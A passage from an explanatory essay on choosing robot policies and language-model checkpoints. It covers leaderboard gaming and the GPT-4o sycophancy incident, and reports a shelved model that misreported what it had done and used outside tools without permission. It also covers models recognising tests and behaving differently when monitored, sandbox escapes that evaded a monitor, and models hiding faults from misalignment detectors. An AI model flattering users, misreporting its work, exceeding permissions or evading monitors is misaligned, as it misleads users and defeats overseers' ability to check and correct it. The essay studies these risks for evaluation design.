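To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies in every set-up, for a total of 4,284 runs. The average progress scores from these runs gave the reference ranking. RoboArena's ranking agreed with it significantly better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 tasks and 44 runs per policy. About 100 comparisons, or 200 runs, were enough for a good ranking.

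For estimating a policy's average success rate over many tasks, testing it on new tasks is more useful than repeating the same ones. Suppose the success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Testing the policy on 17 randomly chosen tasks leaves a standard error of at least about 7 points in its average, however many times the developers repeat each task. A single run on each of 100 randomly chosen tasks leaves a standard error of at most 5 points.

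However, the check favours RoboArena. Its comparisons took place in the same set-ups as the reference runs and made up 1,224 of those 4,284 runs, while the conventional test used different tasks. Comparing both methods with a reference ranking from new sites and tasks would be fairer. The tasks the evaluators chose may also differ from those the robots' eventual users want done.

### The case for controlled repetition

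Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that RoboArena makes it hard to change one condition at a time, and they see smaller controlled experiments as a complement to it. If a policy fails in a dim kitchen with an unusual camera angle, a single run can't show whether the light or the camera caused the failure.

SIMPLER's controlled experiments could separate the effects of camera position, lighting and table surface. For one version of RT-1, moving the camera changed the simulated success rate by an average of 47 percentage points, and changing the lighting changed it by 6. Earlier tests on a real robot had found changes of 46 and 8 points. A developer who knows this can fix the camera in place or choose a policy that tolerates movement. The simulation was less accurate for new table surfaces, which changed success by 14 points in simulation and 39 in the real tests.

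Controlled repetition is also better when the robot will do only a few tasks. RoboArena runs each policy once per set-up, which provides little evidence of how reliable the policy is in any one set-up. For example, a factory may need a robot for a single job that policy A completes 90% of the time and policy B 70%. If each policy tries the job once, there is a 66% chance that both succeed or both fail, and a 7% chance that only B succeeds. With 100 runs each, the expected difference of 20 points is more than three times its standard error, so the factory would almost certainly pick A.

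## Choosing which language model checkpoint to release

Users may ask a language model for help with code, a tax return or a divorce, so a company can't test it on everything it will be asked to do, as a factory can with a robot that has only one job. Companies therefore combine several kinds of evidence when they choose which version to release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company produced and tested new versions of the model behind ChatGPT. It started from a pretrained model, fine-tuned it on good example responses, and then used reinforcement learning with a mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. Developers tested many small changes to this process separately and combined the promising ones in a single candidate. At the time, each candidate went through four kinds of test:

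- Offline evaluations scored it on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness.
- Experts talked to it at length and judged whether its behaviour felt right. OpenAI calls these "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations mostly measured whether a malicious user could get direct help with causing harm, and a bad result could block the release. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (made-up facts), but mainly to track progress.
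- A/B tests gave the candidate to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the current model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 these tests gave conflicting results for an update to GPT-4o. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company weighed a few testers' subjective impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

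According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), the GPT‑4o update finished rolling out on Friday, 25 April, to ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

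OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together made the model more sycophantic. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The A/B test also counted the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to earn approval through flattery would tend to do well both in training and in the test meant to check it. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the model.

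This doesn't mean that experts' unease should always block a release. OpenAI described a case in which the testers were right, but did not say how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Then only about one in six of the updates that worry them is faulty. That is still over three times the rate among all updates, which may justify a delay and a new test aimed at whatever worried them, but not necessarily a rejection.

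OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let behavior problems, such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality, block a launch even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Companies can also compare candidates on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating, on a scale similar to Elo. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies had tested many unreleased variants there and could choose which results to make public. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the months before it released its Llama 4 models.

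Choosing the variant with the highest score can produce the winner's curse, in which the winning score is inflated by luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, a 17-point difference is unremarkable, and the best of 27 equally good variants will score about 20 points too high on average.

LMArena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, and that the paper's simulation wrongly treated the variants as equally good. It argued that the same reasoning would attribute the record of the best shooter in professional basketball to luck. LMArena is right that some of a winner's lead can be real, and how much could be measured with votes collected after the choice.

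But new votes don't correct for a model that suits the leaderboard better than it suits other uses. Singh and colleagues found that training on data from the Arena more than doubled a model's win rate on a test with similar prompts. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third.

A model entered on a leaderboard can rank far above the version that is released. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4, optimised for conversation, on the LMArena leaderboard, where it ranked second. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was customised.

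### A more capable model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in September. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

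If OpenAI had ranked its models by a weighted average, a large enough gain in capability could have outweighed these faults. A minimum standard for alignment (how well a model does what people want) prevents this, and it lets a company reject every new candidate. In 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress. Sixteen months after promising to let such problems block a launch, it cancelled one, and deception was one of the two main reasons.

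A company can also use a model internally without releasing it. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Jain saying that development should be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

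annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a fixed waiting period for this stage. The developer would send an outside auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the checkpoint's exact weights, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for at least ten days, and perhaps eventually 90. The hash would prevent a developer from testing one checkpoint and deploying another. The proposal lets training continue during the wait, because a rule that stopped it would give developers a reason to set aside fewer checkpoints for testing.

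OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), reported that it scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup. The same model therefore gained almost 30 points from a change in the surrounding software. Developers comparing checkpoints need to run them all in the same setup, preferably the one users will get. Neither score measures honesty or respect for a task's limits, and GPT-6.1 Astra had failed on both.

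### When a model recognises a test

Alignment tests work only if the model behaves in them as it would in real use. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it is probably being tested, may behave differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this without acting differently, but AISI also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

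Suppose two candidates both behave well when they suspect a test, but differ in how often they suspect one and in what they do otherwise:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects a test during testing | 96% | 50% |
| Misbehaves when it suspects a test | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Misbehaves when it doesn't | 5% | 2% |
| Misbehaviour measured in testing | 0.3% | 1.05% |
| Misbehaviour in use, if it never suspects a test | 5% | 2% |

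In testing, A misbehaves less than a third as often as B, but in use it would misbehave two and a half times as often. Running ten times as many test cases would give a more precise estimate of A's 0.3% rate in testing, but developers need to know its rate in use. For most changes of conditions, developers can add the missing condition to the test, as the delivery company could by testing its robots in snow. But adding more test cases of the same kind can't show how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. Picking the candidate with the least measured misbehaviour can even favour evaluation awareness.

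Evaluators can make the cases more realistic, or separately analyze those where the model voiced no suspicion. In 10,000 test cases, candidate A would voice no suspicion in about 400 and misbehave in about 20 of those, giving a measured rate of about 5%, which is correct in this example. In practice, though, the cases that arouse no suspicion may be the most ordinary ones, which offer less opportunity to misbehave. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's system card, makes a related objection to OpenAI's published tests, arguing that numbers from mundane tasks can't support general claims about alignment.

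Sorting the cases this way also relies on the model writing down any suspicion that it is being tested. When AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out their working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas no model AISI had previously tested got beyond six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though this was still difficult for them over tens of thousands of words. A model might therefore suspect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

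Monitoring a model after release can catch some of what the tests missed, but this is getting harder too. AISI told models to break out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos, which AISI tested with its safeguards off, refused to try in 64% of the episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

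### Rejecting models instead of training against a detector

Suppose a company's candidate model fails a detector, a test meant to identify misaligned models. The company could train the model until it passes, or discard it and train another in a different way. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues that discarding it is much safer.

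In MacDermott's example, a company has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of them work. Its misalignment detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. When a misaligned model fails, a small change to its weights is enough to make it pass without making it aligned.

If the company adds a penalty for failing the detector to the training objective, training will probably make that small change. The misaligned models then pass as well, so a pass means almost nothing, and the chance that a passing model is aligned is still about 10%. If the company instead leaves the detector out of training and discards every model that fails, Bayes' rule applies:

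odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

The odds before the test are 10 to 90 and the ratio of pass rates is 9, so the odds after a pass are even, or a 50% chance.

MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker. Someone who asks strangers in the street to translate a sentence will probably find one, but a poster offering a million pounds for the translation will attract people who have looked it up.

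The argument holds within its assumptions, but how much the company gains depends on how many models were aligned to begin with:

| Aligned models in the pool | Models trained per pass, on average | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 5.6 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.3 | 8% |

If one model in a hundred is aligned, a model that passes has an 8% chance of being aligned, however many the company has already rejected, because rejecting models doesn't make the detector more accurate. MacDermott concedes this point in an example with a weaker detector. If aligned models are 1% of the pool and twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned.

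If a second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, the chance that a model passing both is aligned would rise from 8% to 45%. But the misaligned models that pass the first detector may be the ones whose faults are hardest to detect. If 60% of them also passed the second, the chance would rise only to 12%.

The detector's error rates are hard to measure. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that one model could give a wrong answer to deceive while another gives the same answer by mistake, so a record of what a model did may not show whether it was misaligned. If the detector actually passed 30% of misaligned models instead of 10%, the chances in the table would fall from 90% to 75%, from 50% to 25%, and from 8% to 3%.

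### What a series of failures reveals

Bayes' rule gives the same answer after any number of rejections only if the company knows what share of its models are aligned. In practice the company doesn't know this, so each failure is evidence that the share is low. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, adds that training runs are rarely independent. They often differ only in a few hyperparameters, and even very different ideas tend to come from the same community of researchers.

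Suppose the company thinks it equally likely that half of its models are aligned or that only one in a hundred is. With MacDermott's detector, the chance that the first passing model is aligned depends on how many failed before it:

| Models that failed before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 9% |

A company that reports only the model that passed therefore leaves out important evidence. MacDermott accepts that filtering helps only when some ideas work and others don't, but doubts that every idea would work even if alignment were easy.

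Cost also limits filtering. In the reply's example, each training run costs $10 billion, and a company might be willing to discard several. If one model in ten is aligned, the company would need 5.6 runs on average to get a model that passes, at a cost of $56 billion. A company that can afford only one run may have to use the model even if it fails, so it should care most about making that first model more likely to be aligned.

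### How repeated revision turns selection into training

When a model fails its tests, companies usually read the failed cases, change the training data or rewards, and test again, rather than start over with an unrelated idea. The test results then shape the model even if no test case enters the training data, so the test becomes less reliable, as any held-out test does with repeated use. This process shapes the model more slowly than adding a penalty to the training objective would, because a pass or fail gives developers far less information than a training algorithm gets when it calculates how to change every weight, although developers learn much more if they read the transcripts.

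MacDermott acknowledges that validation in practice partly resembles training, since researchers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. But he considers it much closer to random resampling, and notes that overfitting to validation data is usually a far smaller problem than overfitting to training data. That experience comes mostly from tasks such as image classification, where the model cannot recognise the test.

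*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) warns that repeated safety training after failures can overfit to the tests that revealed those failures, and may teach a model to hide its misalignment. The Alice and Bob experiment suggests one way this could happen without any intent to deceive. Training on one kind of prompt strengthened whichever component did well on it, even if that component failed on other kinds. Training on prompts that look like tests could likewise strengthen a component that does well on those prompts but fails on others.

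Revision can also work, though. Suppose developers revise every failed model until it passes. In a third of the misaligned models this removes the fault, and in the rest it only hides the fault from the detector. The aligned models stay aligned. The chance that a passing model is aligned is then:

| Aligned models at the start | Failures discarded | Failures revised until they pass |
|---|---|---|
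| 1 in 2 | 90% | 65% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 31% |

The main point of *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* is that discarding is better when aligned models are fairly common, but revision is better when they are rare, even though it hides the fault twice as often as it removes it. Training against a test makes a pass less informative but can also make aligned models more common, so the better choice depends on the combined effect. If one model in a hundred is aligned at the start, revision is better if it removes the fault in more than about 8% of the misaligned models that fail. If one in ten is aligned, revision has to remove the fault in about half of those that fail.

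Nobody knows the real fraction, and the detector can't reveal it because every revised model passes. Developers could estimate it with a second detector that played no part in the revisions. If that detector had the same error rates, and the faults hidden from the first detector were not also hidden from it, a pass would raise the 31% to about 80%. A company with several detectors can therefore use some to guide training and keep others for the final decision. It could check beforehand whether they are independent enough by training a deliberately flawed model against one and measuring how much worse the others become at detecting the flaw.

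Others are more willing to train against detectors. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a detector lets researchers study how to prevent or remove misalignment by iterating, or even training, against it, and that more robust detectors are more useful for this. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training on imperfect measures of good behaviour can help produce good behaviour, and suggests that current language models, which are already fairly well aligned in some important ways, may be evidence of this. Such evidence is hard to interpret if the models recognise tests well, since removing a fault and hiding it both improve test results.

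The reply to MacDermott also suggests testing earlier in training, when a model is less able to fool a test and its values may be easier to change. It recommends using good detectors on throwaway runs to find out which training ideas fail, so that the company can abandon those ideas instead of repairing the models they produced.

Chen and colleagues try to predict faults even earlier, from the training data. Their forecaster combines a language model's assessment of a dataset with simple statistics, such as how often each fault has appeared after earlier training runs. On a test set split evenly between datasets that made a fault more common and datasets that didn't, it was right 69.7% of the time, while leading language models asked directly did little better than chance. That isn't accurate enough to replace tests of the trained model. Removing the examples it flagged from a real dataset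 usually reduced misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, but gave little advantage in an audit based on open-ended conversations.
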